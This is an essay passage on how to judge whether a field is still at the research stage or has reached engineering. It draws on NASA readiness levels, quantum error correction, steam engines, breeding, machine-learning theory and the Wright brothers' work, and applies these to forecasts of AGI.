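People can also apply a correct limit too broadly. In 1873 Ernst Abbe concluded that a light microscope cannot separate two points less than about half a wavelength of light apart, or roughly 200 nanometres. Most microscopists accepted this as final for over a century. Stefan Hell and others then got around it by switching fluorescent molecules on and off so that neighbouring ones did not all shine at once, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2014. Abbe's formula still holds for the ordinary microscopes he had in mind.

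### Tests that depend on results

If a field is in its engineering stage, extra money and staff should reliably bring it closer to its goal. The Human Genome Project's laboratories knew how to read short stretches of DNA and fit them together, so adding machines and technicians produced more sequence. In the roughly fifteen months to mid-2000, they went from covering about a tenth of the genome to more than nine-tenths.

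Money can buy steady progress along a path that stops short of the goal. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a carriage whose team of horses has doubled from one to two to four to eight. Somebody who extends the trend might expect a horse-drawn carriage to pull a skyscraper before long. Vehicles did keep getting more powerful, but only because people invented several more technologies. Growth in the power of vehicles is therefore weak evidence about what horses can do, and an observer has to find out whether the method stayed the same throughout.

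Demski's definition of a "right paradigm" also refers to resources. By a paradigm he means a collection of concepts, terminology, styles of argument, standards of rigour and practical know-how. The right paradigm for superintelligence, AI that can do almost anything better than humans, is one adequate to produce it given reasonable time, talent and other resources. He was answering Benson-Tilsen, who had complained that the phrase is vague. Benson-Tilsen had pointed out that AGI will be a computer program, so in one sense the theory of universal computation is already the right paradigm, although it leaves almost everything about the program open. Demski replied that the theory doesn't qualify under his definition.

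His definition is close to that of the engineering stage, but it leaves open whether reasonable resources include the time talented people may need to think of a missing idea. If they do, a field can have the right paradigm while it is still in its research stage. Demski suggested specifying the amounts of resources, which would make the claim testable. Even then, an observer would have to wait until people had used the resources to know whether they were enough.

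Accurate estimates of cost and schedule are another sign that people know what they are doing. GAO's *NASA* (2026) is an annual review of the space agency's major projects by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Of 18 projects that were building and testing their designs, 16 reported no delay over the previous year and 15 no cost overrun. This is partly because NASA commits to a cost and a date only after a project's preliminary design, by which point the team is supposed to have finished developing its technology.

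Projects overrun for many reasons besides missing ideas. The Orion crew capsule accounts for almost three-quarters of the nearly $4.7 billion in cumulative overruns across the 18 projects, but in April 2026 it carried astronauts around the Moon and back. Conversely, a laboratory can finish a three-year project on time and on budget without finding the superconductor it was looking for. Managers can also revise an estimate until the project meets it. NASA sets a new baseline when a project's development cost grows by 30 per cent or more, so a project can meet its current baseline after overrunning its original one.

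The last test is whether people with ordinary training can succeed, which Shaw treats as a mark of engineering. Few people outside Bell Laboratories could make a transistor in the first years after its invention there in 1947. In April 1952 Bell taught its methods to engineers from about 40 companies that had bought licences, and some of these companies were soon manufacturing transistors.

But ordinary practitioners can succeed with a recipe that nobody understands. From 1795, ships' surgeons in the Royal Navy prevented scurvy by giving sailors lemon juice. Nobody knew about vitamin C, so when the navy switched to West Indian limes in the 1860s, it did not realise that their juice contained much less of it. Scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875–76. The surgeons had a decent handle on preventing scurvy with lemons, but not with other fruit.

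### Technology readiness levels

NASA combines several of these tests in its *technology readiness levels* (TRLs), a scale for rating how mature a technology is. According to the National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels*, NASA introduced the scale in the 1980s with seven levels and later expanded it to nine. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists the evidence a team needs for each:

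| Level | What the developers have achieved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | Peer-reviewed publication of the underlying research |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or application | Written description of its feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Shown a proof of concept for the critical function | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | Made a component or rough assembly work in the laboratory | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
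| 5 | Made it work in the relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system or subsystem in the relevant environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype of the system in its operational environment | Test results that agree with predictions |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it for flight | Test results that verify predictions |
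| 9 | Used the system successfully in missions | Records of how it performed |

The "relevant environment" reproduces the conditions most likely to cause trouble in use, such as vacuum or radiation for a spacecraft part. From level 3 to level 8, the team must have a working device and must also have predicted how it would perform. NASA therefore relies mainly on the prediction test, and applies it to larger and more realistic versions of the technology at each stage.

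Weapons buyers also adopted the scale. US law requires an official to certify, before a major weapons programme enters full development, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. GAO has long argued that programmes which start with immature technology run late and over budget, and its *TRA Guide*, a handbook on assessing readiness, supports this with four examples. The Comanche helicopter started with five critical technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its cost grew by 101 per cent and its schedule by 120 per cent. An anti-armour munition started with five at levels 2 and 3, and its cost grew by 88 per cent and its schedule by 62 per cent. A Hughes satellite with a new solar array at level 6 had no overruns, and neither did a Jaguar car with two technologies at level 8.

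These figures, from GAO's *Best Practices* of 1999, are suggestive but can't settle the matter. The two troubled products were military and the two successful ones were commercial, and the military products also depended on more new technologies. GAO notes that the Army changed the Comanche's scope, funding and pace because of concerns about affordability, which also raised its cost.

Statistical studies partly support GAO, with better evidence linking readiness to delay than to cost. *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015) found that weapons programmes with mature technology had smaller schedule changes, but no difference in cost changes. Programmes with mature designs, measured by the share of engineering drawings ready for release, had smaller changes in both. *An Analysis of Science and Technology Program Performance*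 examined earlier-stage defence programmes and found that those with mature technologies were less likely to run late but more likely to have above-average cost growth. Those programmes also had larger contracts, which may explain part of the difference.

A readiness level is also a poor guide to how long the next step will take. Coughlin (2026), in the *Journal of Cost Analysis and Parametrics*, fitted a statistical model to 10,490 completed NASA technology projects, allowing for those that stalled or that NASA cancelled. The model gives a project at level 2 a 41 per cent chance of reaching level 5 within two years, and a 90 per cent chance within eight and a half. It puts the median time from level 3 to level 4 at about 150 days, but around a third of projects take less than 53 days or more than 430. Most of the projects started at levels 2 to 4 and ended at levels 3 to 6, so the model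 is much less informative about the last steps to a finished system.

GAO lists further weaknesses in these assessments. An assessment stays valid for perhaps one to six months, and organisations differ over what counts as a relevant environment. Contractors tend to be optimistic before winning a contract, and programme managers may accept an immature technology because they need its promised performance to get funding. When the government committed to a new series of weather satellites, only one of 14 critical technologies was mature, and further testing showed that another was less mature than people had thought. Some agencies therefore use separate methods to estimate how hard the next level will be to reach, including the chance that nobody will reach it.

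### DiVincenzo's criteria and quantum computing in 2026

A readiness level applies to a particular technology, but a young field may have many rival technologies for the same purpose. Physicists have tried to make qubits from trapped ions, nuclei, superconducting circuits, photons and other systems. In 2000 David DiVincenzo, in *The Physical Implementation of Quantum Computation*, set out five requirements that any of them would have to meet:

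- a scalable physical system with well-characterised qubits
- a way to put the qubits into a simple known state at the start
- qubits that keep their quantum state for much longer than an operation takes
- a universal set of *gates*, the basic operations from which one can compose any quantum program
- a way to measure individual qubits.

He added two requirements for communication between quantum computers. The hardware must be able to convert stationary qubits into moving ones and back, and to send the moving ones faithfully between locations.

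DiVincenzo's criteria break the goal of building a quantum computer into parts, and much of the difficulty lies in the word "scalable". *Climbing Mount Scalable* analyses one condition for scalability, that the machine's demand for physical resources must not grow exponentially, and stresses that this is necessary but far from sufficient. The criteria also set no error rate. *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm* adds that error rates must be well below a critical threshold, or error correction takes excessive work.

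The threshold comes from the theory of quantum error correction. As Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026), in *Scalable logical qubits*, recall, physicists did not know at first whether they could protect quantum information from noise at all. Peter Shor supplied the missing idea in 1995. A machine can spread the information of one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits and repeatedly make measurements that reveal errors without revealing the information itself. More physical qubits allow it to correct more errors, but they also bring more errors to correct. If each component fails with probability p, and p is below a threshold p_th, the benefit is larger than the harm. The logical error rate is then roughly proportional to

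(p/p_th)^((d+1)/2),

where d is the *distance* of the code, a measure of how many errors it takes to corrupt the logical qubit. Raising d by 2 should divide the error rate by p_th/p.

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested this on Helios, a trapped-ion computer made by the company Quantinuum. They stored a logical qubit through 20 rounds of error correction, thousands of times, at three distances:

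| Distance | Physical qubits | Failures / runs | Error rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 178 / 15,840 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 17 / 21,600 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 3 / 29,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Each increase in distance cut the error rate by a factor of about 12. The distance 7 result is based on only three failures, so the true error rate could easily be half or twice the measured one. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that a different code also suppressed errors on Helios, by a factor of about 4.5.

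Quantum computing now does well on the prediction test when the task is storing a logical qubit. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks to interpret the error measurements, using only data from a simulation of the Helios quantum computer. Both networks worked on the real machine without further training, with results close to those of the best conventional methods. The simulation must therefore have captured most of what goes wrong in the hardware.

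They could also trace many of the failures to their causes. They estimate that gates between two qubits cause 43 per cent of the errors that limit the suppression, storing and moving the ions 36 per cent, and measuring and resetting neighbouring qubits 13 per cent. Early in the experiment, some error measurements were suspiciously high in certain rounds. The team traced this to a fault in how Helios tracked the phase of its qubits, and corrected it in software.

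Researchers have had more trouble explaining errors in complete algorithms. In *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026), a team ran a method for solving linear equations on Helios and got a wrong reading on some qubits more than 30 per cent of the time. Gate errors could not account for this. The team suspected errors in idle qubits but did not know whether those were enough.

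Physicists know a good deal about what will not work. For example, running a program many times without correction and keeping only the runs in which no error appears is impractical for long programs. If each operation fails once in a thousand times, a program of 10,000 operations will run without error about once in 22,000 attempts, and a program of 20,000 operations about once in 490 million. Troyer and colleagues therefore conclude that this method can help error correction but can't replace it.

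They estimate that useful applications begin at around 100 logical qubits with error rates of about 10⁻¹⁰. If the twelvefold suppression continued, the Helios code would reach that rate per round at distance 17. With the same layout, each logical qubit would need 433 physical qubits, so 100 logical qubits would need about 43,000, compared with the 98 in Helios. Engineers make this sort of calculation, but it assumes that a machine hundreds of times larger would have the same error rates and no new kinds of error. One encouraging sign is that errors in one Helios round were related only to those in the rounds immediately before and after.

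Troyer and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the hardware company Qolab, reserve the term *scalable logical qubit* for one that meets four conditions:

- Repeated error correction sustains it throughout a computation.
- It supports a universal set of operations, with corrections that the machine works out in real time.
- Its error rate falls predictably as the designers add physical qubits.
- There is a credible path to hundreds or thousands of such qubits.

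They add that each further tenfold cut in errors should take about the same number of extra physical qubits. The Helios code doesn't meet this criterion, because going from distance 3 to 5 took 24 more qubits and going from 5 to 7 took 36.

The experiment by Lavasani and colleagues meets the condition about falling error rates and, for storage, the condition about repeated correction. It does not yet meet the condition about universal operations. The team worked out the corrections after the runs finished, although one of their methods was fast enough to keep up with the machine. They also used only *Clifford gates*, a limited set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently. Other groups have demonstrated further elements on other hardware, but a useful computer needs all of them in one machine.

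IBM (2026) announced in July that it and the University of Chicago had used logical circuits for a computation beyond the reach of leading classical simulation methods. The *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (2026) describes a far more capable machine that the US Department of Energy hopes to have in the early to mid 2030s, with at least 1,000 logical qubits and the ability to perform at least a billion of the harder logical operations. Storing a logical qubit is now close to engineering. For the larger machine, physicists have a theory of what is needed and know of no missing idea, but they can't yet rely on their methods at that size.

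### Which tests work in advance

If nobody has reached a goal, observers can usually apply tests that depend on results only to easier goals. They can see, for example, whether money has brought progress so far, but not whether it will keep doing so until the goal is reached.

| Test | When it is most useful | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance predicted before building | In advance | Predicting the wrong quantity |
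| Proof of concept for every core element | In advance | A mechanism that weakens with size |
| Breakdown into parts with known solutions | In advance | Parts that don't work together |
| Failures traced to causes | In advance, once there are prototypes | A known cause without a remedy |
| Knowledge of what will not work | In advance | A limit that applies only to familiar designs |
| Progress that rises with money and staff | In hindsight | A method that runs out before the goal |
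| Accurate cost and schedule estimates | In hindsight | Poor management, or revised estimates |
| Success by ordinary practitioners | In hindsight | A recipe that fails when conditions change |

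## Whether a field can be engineered without being understood

The outbreak of scurvy after the Royal Navy switched from lemons to limes supports the view that engineers need a theory of what they build. The argument for it has three steps:

- People can engineer something only if they can say beforehand how a new design will perform.
- Nobody has tested a new design, so the record of earlier designs can't show how it will perform.
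- The only other way to find out beforehand is to calculate it from a theory, a general explanation of why such designs work.

If this is right, a field without a theory is still in its research stage, no matter how well its products work. Machine learning would be an example, since its practitioners build systems they can't fully explain.

An engineering stage by definition requires prediction, but the argument is wrong about the record of earlier designs, which can support predictions about new ones. A firm whose 50-metre and 55-metre versions of a bridge are standing has excellent evidence about a 52-metre version, even if nobody has ever built one. The record stops helping only when a new design differs a lot from the old ones, or differs in some small way that turns out to matter.

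### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712, more than a century before anyone had a theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. Engineers compared engines by their *duty*, the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot per bushel of coal. In 1772 John Smeaton built a Newcomen engine with a duty of 9.45 million, almost twice what others had managed. James Watt then condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder stayed hot. His engines reached 19 to 20 million, according to figures quoted by Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history. At that duty, an engine still turned only about 2 per cent of the coal's energy into work.

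Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged many customers a third of the value of the coal they saved by replacing a Newcomen engine with one of Watt's. The partners could make a living from such contracts only because they knew quite well how their engines would perform. Watt had measured how much heat it takes to boil water, but he had no theory that set a limit on an engine's efficiency.

Watt did worse when he predicted the effect of a new method. He calculated that shutting off the steam early in the stroke and letting it expand would raise the duty to 26 million. Lean, a chronicler of the Cornish mine engines who favoured Watt over his rival Richard Trevithick, found no record of any engine doing this.

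Cornish engineers later gained far more from expansion by using steam at high pressure. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) describes a long run of small, empirical improvements up to the 1850s, while a theory of heat slowly took shape. Existing theory could even mislead people. The Cornish engines performed as well as reported, but in 1838 G. H. Palmer argued that the engineers must be exaggerating, because their results contradicted the accepted view that heat is a fluid called caloric.

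Thermodynamics was most useful for judging engines that nobody had built. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Carnot's 1824 book with creating the science. Engineers gradually took it up from the middle of the century, and found that steam engines compared badly with an ideal engine. *Twilight of the Steam Age, Part 1* (2024) explains why. An efficient engine needs its working fluid to be as hot as possible, but very hot steam reaches pressures that iron and steel could not contain. This made engineers more interested in internal combustion. Rudolf Diesel planned his engine from Carnot's theory, and in 1897 a test engine turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's energy into work, well above the steam engines of the day. Even with the theory, he spent four years on trial and error and had to give up the cycle he had first calculated.

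### Breeding before genetics

Animal breeders got results long before they had a theory of inheritance. In the eighteenth century Robert Bakewell bred sheep that fattened sooner by choosing the parents carefully and mating close relatives. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until 1900.

An experiment with maize shows how far selection can go. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins at the University of Illinois started with 163 ears that averaged a little under 5 per cent oil, and planted seed from the oiliest. His successors repeated this every generation, and after a hundred generations the kernels contained about 20 per cent. That was far outside the range of the original plants, and Hopkins could not have promised it at the start, but each generation differed only slightly from the last, and the breeders measured it before going on.

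Breeders later got a partial theory that works without identifying any genes. If the chosen parents exceed the average of their generation by S, their offspring will exceed it by about

R = h²S,

where h², the *heritability*, is the share of the variation that parents pass on in this way. Suppose sheep average 4 kilograms of wool, the chosen parents average 5, and h² is 0.4. The next generation should then average about 4.4. Breeders have to measure h² in their own animals, and it changes as selection uses up the variation. So the formula is reliable for the next few generations but doesn't show where progress will end.

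Genetics also led to a method that breeders would probably not have found by always keeping the best plants. In 1908 George Shull proposed inbreeding maize for several generations, which produces weak plants, and then crossing two of the inbred lines. The hybrids were vigorous and uniform, and American maize yields began to rise after farmers adopted them in the 1930s.

Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* criticises people who expect AGI soon because they see nothing in the way. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had pointed out to him that things that grow do tend to succeed if nothing stops them. Animal breeders get what they select for while understanding almost nothing of what happens inside the animal. Benson-Tilsen accepted this but thought it had little to do with AGI, because breeders select from material that evolution has already optimised.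 A breeder can assume that a lamb will grow a working liver. He wrote that AI developers were tinkering with circuits that a training algorithm had found from scratch. If they were instead mixing and mutating detailed simulations of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

He similarly explained that experienced designers can trust an idea with no obvious flaw because they have made things like it before, and their knowledge fills in the details. Nobody has that kind of experience with AGI.

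Language models may not start from scratch in the relevant sense. People wrote the training text with evolved brains, using concepts that earlier generations had refined. Developers then adapt the trained model with smaller rounds of training, which looks rather like selecting from existing stock. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite evidence that such fine-tuning is close to a regime in which a network's internal features hardly change. Benson-Tilsen himself wrote that a language model's concepts are mostly "in the data".

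He regards that as a weakness, because text contains the products of human thinking, whereas a flock of sheep contains the machinery of growth itself. In comments on the essay, he compared language models with search engines. A search engine that produces excellent poetry after a few keystrokes can look like a huge advance, but a person wrote the poem. The comparison is too harsh as it stands, since a language model can write a new poem. But a model could recombine concepts fluently and still be poor at forming new ones.

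Benson-Tilsen suggested testing this by removing everything related to angular momentum from a model's training text, then giving the model some examples and seeing whether it could answer questions about the subject. When another commenter, Nick Tarleton, later said he expected a near-future model to be able to do this, Benson-Tilsen replied that he would not be very surprised either, but that he now thought he had specified the experiment badly. Textbooks define angular momentum using the cross product, which mathematicians developed well after physicists had worked out the concept, so it was unclear whether to remove the cross product as well. Text is probably comparable to breeding stock for tasks that people have written about at length, but his difficulty suggests that nobody can easily separate what a model found in the text from what it worked out.

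### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, machine-learning researchers argued in public about their field's lack of theory. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, had won a prize for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that it relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that researchers understood very poorly.

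Some of the evidence concerned *gradient descent*, the standard way to train a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its error. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht described two cases in which changing the order in which a computer added up numbers could drastically change the result of training. They withdrew a third example after a colleague traced it to a software bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1, causing a division by zero. They also said that researchers keep adjusting their networks until the usual training methods can fit them. A network may then do worse on new data when trained with a method that reduces its training error faster.

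In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, called the alchemy label insulting and wrong. He argued that devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as with the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He compared criticising the field for its lack of theory to criticising Watt for not being Carnot. He thought that theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when they have practical importance. He also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous. Researchers had neglected neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although in practice it did.

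LeCun was right about steam, but "almost always" is too strong. James Clerk Maxwell predicted electromagnetic waves more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them, and radio followed from that work. LeCun could list radio only because he compared it with information theory, which came later. Physicists also had a theory of the nuclear chain reaction before they built a reactor. Even where the device came first, as with Watt's steam engine, this shows only that people can build some things without a theory, not that they can build whatever they want next.

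In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that alchemical approaches were important because they speed the field up, and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what a few experts knew by intuition, but he did not ask people to wait for a theory. In their addendum, he and Recht asked for controlled experiments like those of physicists, in place of "trying things until they work". This is close to what Durand and Lesley did with propellers. The two sides therefore disagreed less about theory than the word "alchemy" suggested. VentureBeat later reported that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had also used the word, and that LeCun had again replied that deep learning was genuine engineering and empirical science.

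*Looking for car keys under the streetlight* mentions that its author makes the same comparison when teaching cryptography, to describe the field before Claude Shannon and others gave it a theory. The comparison suits cryptography particularly well because a cipher can resist every attack its designer tries and still be weak against one the designer didn't think of, and an enemy will look for that attack.

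### Beyond the tested range

People can *control* something, meaning that they reliably get the result they want, without *understanding* why their methods work. Trial and error can give them control over designs and conditions like those they have tested. They can extend that range in small steps, as the maize breeders did, if each step takes little time and money and a failure does little harm. Theory matters more when they have to take a large step, as the collapse of the Dee bridge showed.

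Bridge builders often have to take such a step. In 1900 Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer for a railway bridge over the St Lawrence River near Quebec, recommended lengthening its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which would make it the longest in the world, 90 feet longer than those of the Forth Bridge in Scotland.

If engineers multiply every dimension of a bridge by k, its weight grows by a factor of k³ but the cross-section of each member grows by only k², so the stress from the bridge's own weight grows by k. The extra 200 feet here makes k 1,800/1,600, or 1.125, so an exact enlargement would weigh 42 per cent more and its members would carry 12.5 per cent more of this stress. Engineers can thicken the members, but that adds more weight.

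Galileo published this reasoning in 1638, and the Quebec designers certainly knew it, but they calculated the stresses from an early estimate of the bridge's weight that was too low, and did not revise it in time. When Cooper learned that the true stresses would be perhaps 7 to 10 per cent higher, much of the steel was already in place, and he accepted the increase.

The designers' second mistake was harder to prevent with the theory available. The lower members, which were in compression, each consisted of four steel ribs held together by a light lattice of bars. A long member can buckle under a much smaller load than would crush it. Engineers had formulas for solid columns but no good theory of how strong the lattice had to be, and nobody had tested built-up columns close to this size. In August 1907 workers noticed that one member was bending. On the 29th the lower members near the south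 pier buckled and the southern half of the bridge fell, killing 75 men.

A royal commission blamed both the design of these members and the failure to revise the weight. It also found that engineers did not know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically, though they could build a safe one by using considerably more metal than better knowledge would require. So engineers can sometimes make up for missing theory with a large safety margin, provided they know that the theory is missing and which part needs the extra strength.

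Machine-learning developers face a similar problem when they enlarge a network. They have to choose a *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, but trying many values on a very large network takes too much computation. Simon and colleagues show that for language models with the standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as the width, or number of units in each layer, grows. A developer who reused the rate from a small model would therefore set it too high.

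Theorists found a way around this by writing the learning rate as η₀ × width^c and asking which exponents allow useful training as the width goes to infinity. With every workable choice, the network's internal features either stay frozen during training or change as the network learns. Developers want them to change, and this requirement fixes how the learning rate and other settings should depend on width. In the results that Simon and colleagues show, the best η₀ then stays nearly constant as width grows, so developers can tune a narrow model, which takes less compute, and reuse its settings in a wide one. The theory strictly covers only infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes. But it lets developers make a large increase in width for which they would have chosen the wrong settings if they had relied on experience with the standard set-up.

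Where no theory is available, progress depends partly on having new things to try. In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's essay, Vladimir Nesov argued that experts can find simple, informative experiments by intuition as long as a field keeps getting new components. Once new components stop coming and most of the simple combinations have been tried, the remaining experiments are more complicated, and designing them takes a better understanding. In 2023 he thought AI had many new components that nobody had yet explored. He wrote that there was no clear theory for predicting whether they would be enough for AGI.

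### How much theory can explain in 2026

Simon and colleagues are optimistic about theory, but they write that training and applying large models "remains more alchemy than science". Researchers can record every weight at every step and know the exact rule that changes it, but training is still hard to explain because billions of weights affect one another and the data have a structure that nobody has described well. They expect a first-principles account of large language models to take considerable time, and think that theories of separate parts will be useful sooner, as the theory of learning rates already is.

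Theorists have made good progress on how training changes a network's weights. If the error near a minimum rises with curvature λ in some direction, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. When λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. In many networks, the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Theorists have explained that it hovers because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. They can also predict the path of training closely for some realistic networks when every step uses the whole data set. But they still lack a quantitative explanation of why the curvature rises in realistic networks, and they don't know why some training methods consistently work better than others for language models.

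Scaling laws are a harder test. Developers fit them to measurements, much as breeders measure heritability, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict their exponents across realistic settings. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have done so for small models whose performance the amount of training text limits. They start from two properties of the text:

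- The statistical link between two tokens (words or pieces of words) weakens as the distance n between them grows, roughly as n^(−β).
- A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. With n earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by roughly n^(−γ).

A model that trains on P tokens can detect a link only if it is stronger than the random noise in the sample, which shrinks as P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest context that the model can use, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss should approach the minimum as

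P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35 per cent of the avoidable loss on the stories and 28 per cent on the articles. Training results matched both exponents within the margins of error.

This is impressive, but a developer could not yet make this prediction before training anything, because Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from models they had already trained on the same text. Their models could also use only a few tens of tokens of context, while leading developers train on trillions of tokens and use contexts of more than 100,000.

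It is also unclear how much scaling laws depend on language in particular. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that models learning to predict random walks follow power laws nearly as well as models of natural language do, and sometimes better. It also reports that extrapolations can go wrong when researchers leave out the part of the loss that no model can remove, because they can then easily underestimate an exponent by more than a factor of two. A curve that fits existing models well may still be badly wrong about a much larger one.

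Explaining what a finished model does is a separate problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to identify the computations inside a trained network. Researchers can now extract many recognisable features from large models and trace the circuits behind some tasks, but many behaviours remain unexplained. Methods that need little computing power give only a coarse picture, and detailed ones can need more than is practical for the largest models. Researchers often study a simpler substitute that imitates the model's internal activity, but a circuit found in the substitute may not exist in the model, because two networks can produce the same output in different ways.

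Some of these methods give control without much understanding. Researchers can add a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers, to a model's internal activity to make a chosen behaviour more likely, such as refusing a request. Barez and colleagues report that this can work reliably on inputs like those used to develop the vector, but much less well on others. Until someone can explain more of what the model computes, developers have to test it to find the inputs where steering is less reliable.

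## How past judgements turned out

### Powered flight

In September 1901 two Americans gave opposite verdicts on the flying machine. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, in *Is the Airship Coming?*, argued that carrying even one man through the air would take "some new metal or some new force". Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, told a society of engineers that people already knew how to build wings, engines and propellers good enough to fly. He said the only major problem left was balancing and steering.

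Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area. He concluded that the first successful machine would be built by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect. The geometry is right, but lift also grows with the square of the speed. The larger machine can make up the difference by flying about 1.4 times as fast, which takes about 1.4 times as much power per pound. Engines were improving by much more than that. Octave Chanute, an engineer who experimented with gliders, said when introducing Wright that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. Newcomb had applied a real limit too broadly, as microscopists did with Abbe's.

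Wright's breakdown of the problem was much better, but he underestimated what was left. That summer he and his brother Orville had flown a glider that lifted far less than they had calculated. Engineers estimated lift as

L = kSV²C,

where S is the wing area, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat plate. In Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers recall that recognised authorities differed by 50 per cent even over k. The usual value was about 0.005 pounds, but the Wrights' own results pointed to about 0.0033, which takes a third off every estimate of lift. They also suspected the values of C published by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot who had died in a crash in 1896. According to *Kitty Hawk in a Box*, they later found that his data were correct.

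To get reliable figures, the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. The pressure on a square plate was greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, which looked absurd. They checked this result by fixing two plates to a weathervane at 80 degrees to each other. If the measurement was right, the vane would swing away from the wind instead of pointing into it, and it did. In the autumn of 1902 they made nearly 1,000 flights in a new glider, and these confirmed their figures.

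The Wright brothers could now calculate much of a powered aeroplane's performance before building it. Ship designers had no propeller theory the brothers could borrow, so the brothers spent months working one out. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine power they received into useful work, about a third more than earlier experimenters had managed. Chanute warned that the driving chains might waste 20 per cent of the engine's power, more than the design had to spare. The brothers hung bags of sand from a chain to measure the friction and found a loss of 5 per cent, as they had originally assumed. On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, they made four flights, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds.

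Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, decided that research on flight was over after his unmanned, steam-driven models flew more than half a mile in 1896. In an essay reprinted by Library of America (2013), he declared that he had shown mechanical flight to be practicable and would leave its "commercial and practical development" to others. But the US War Department then paid him to build a machine that could carry a pilot, and he enlarged the models about fourfold. Langley (1902), in *The Langley Aerodrome*, described his method as making every part almost too light to hold together, waiting for something to break, and strengthening the weakest part. This is reasonable with a cheap model but not with a man aboard, and the models couldn't show whether a pilot could steer. The full-sized machine had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights', but it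 fell into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* recounts that after the October crash, the New York Times suggested a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. That same month, Newcomb asked how an airman could ever stop without falling, although the Wrights had already landed about a thousand times. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage.

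Most people took years to accept that the Wright brothers had solved the problem of flight. Reporters who came to see the aeroplane in 1904 lost interest when its engine ran badly. The brothers still couldn't always recover from a turn, which they fixed only in September 1905. Neighbours then watched them fly for many miles, but according to *They Wouldn't Believe*, most Americans dismissed such reports, partly because eminent scientists had explained why flight was impossible. By 1908 the Wrights could promise a performance in advance, as a construction firm does with a bridge. Their government contract was for a machine that would carry two men at 40 miles an hour, with fuel for 125 miles.

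In 1897, Langley would have failed a test that required a proof of concept for every core element, because he had none for control by a pilot. The prediction test would have shown by late 1902 that the Wrights were close to success, but an outsider could hardly have applied it because the brothers had not published their measurements. Two people can therefore understand a subject fairly well while everyone else has good reason to think it is still in its research stage.

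### The atomic bomb

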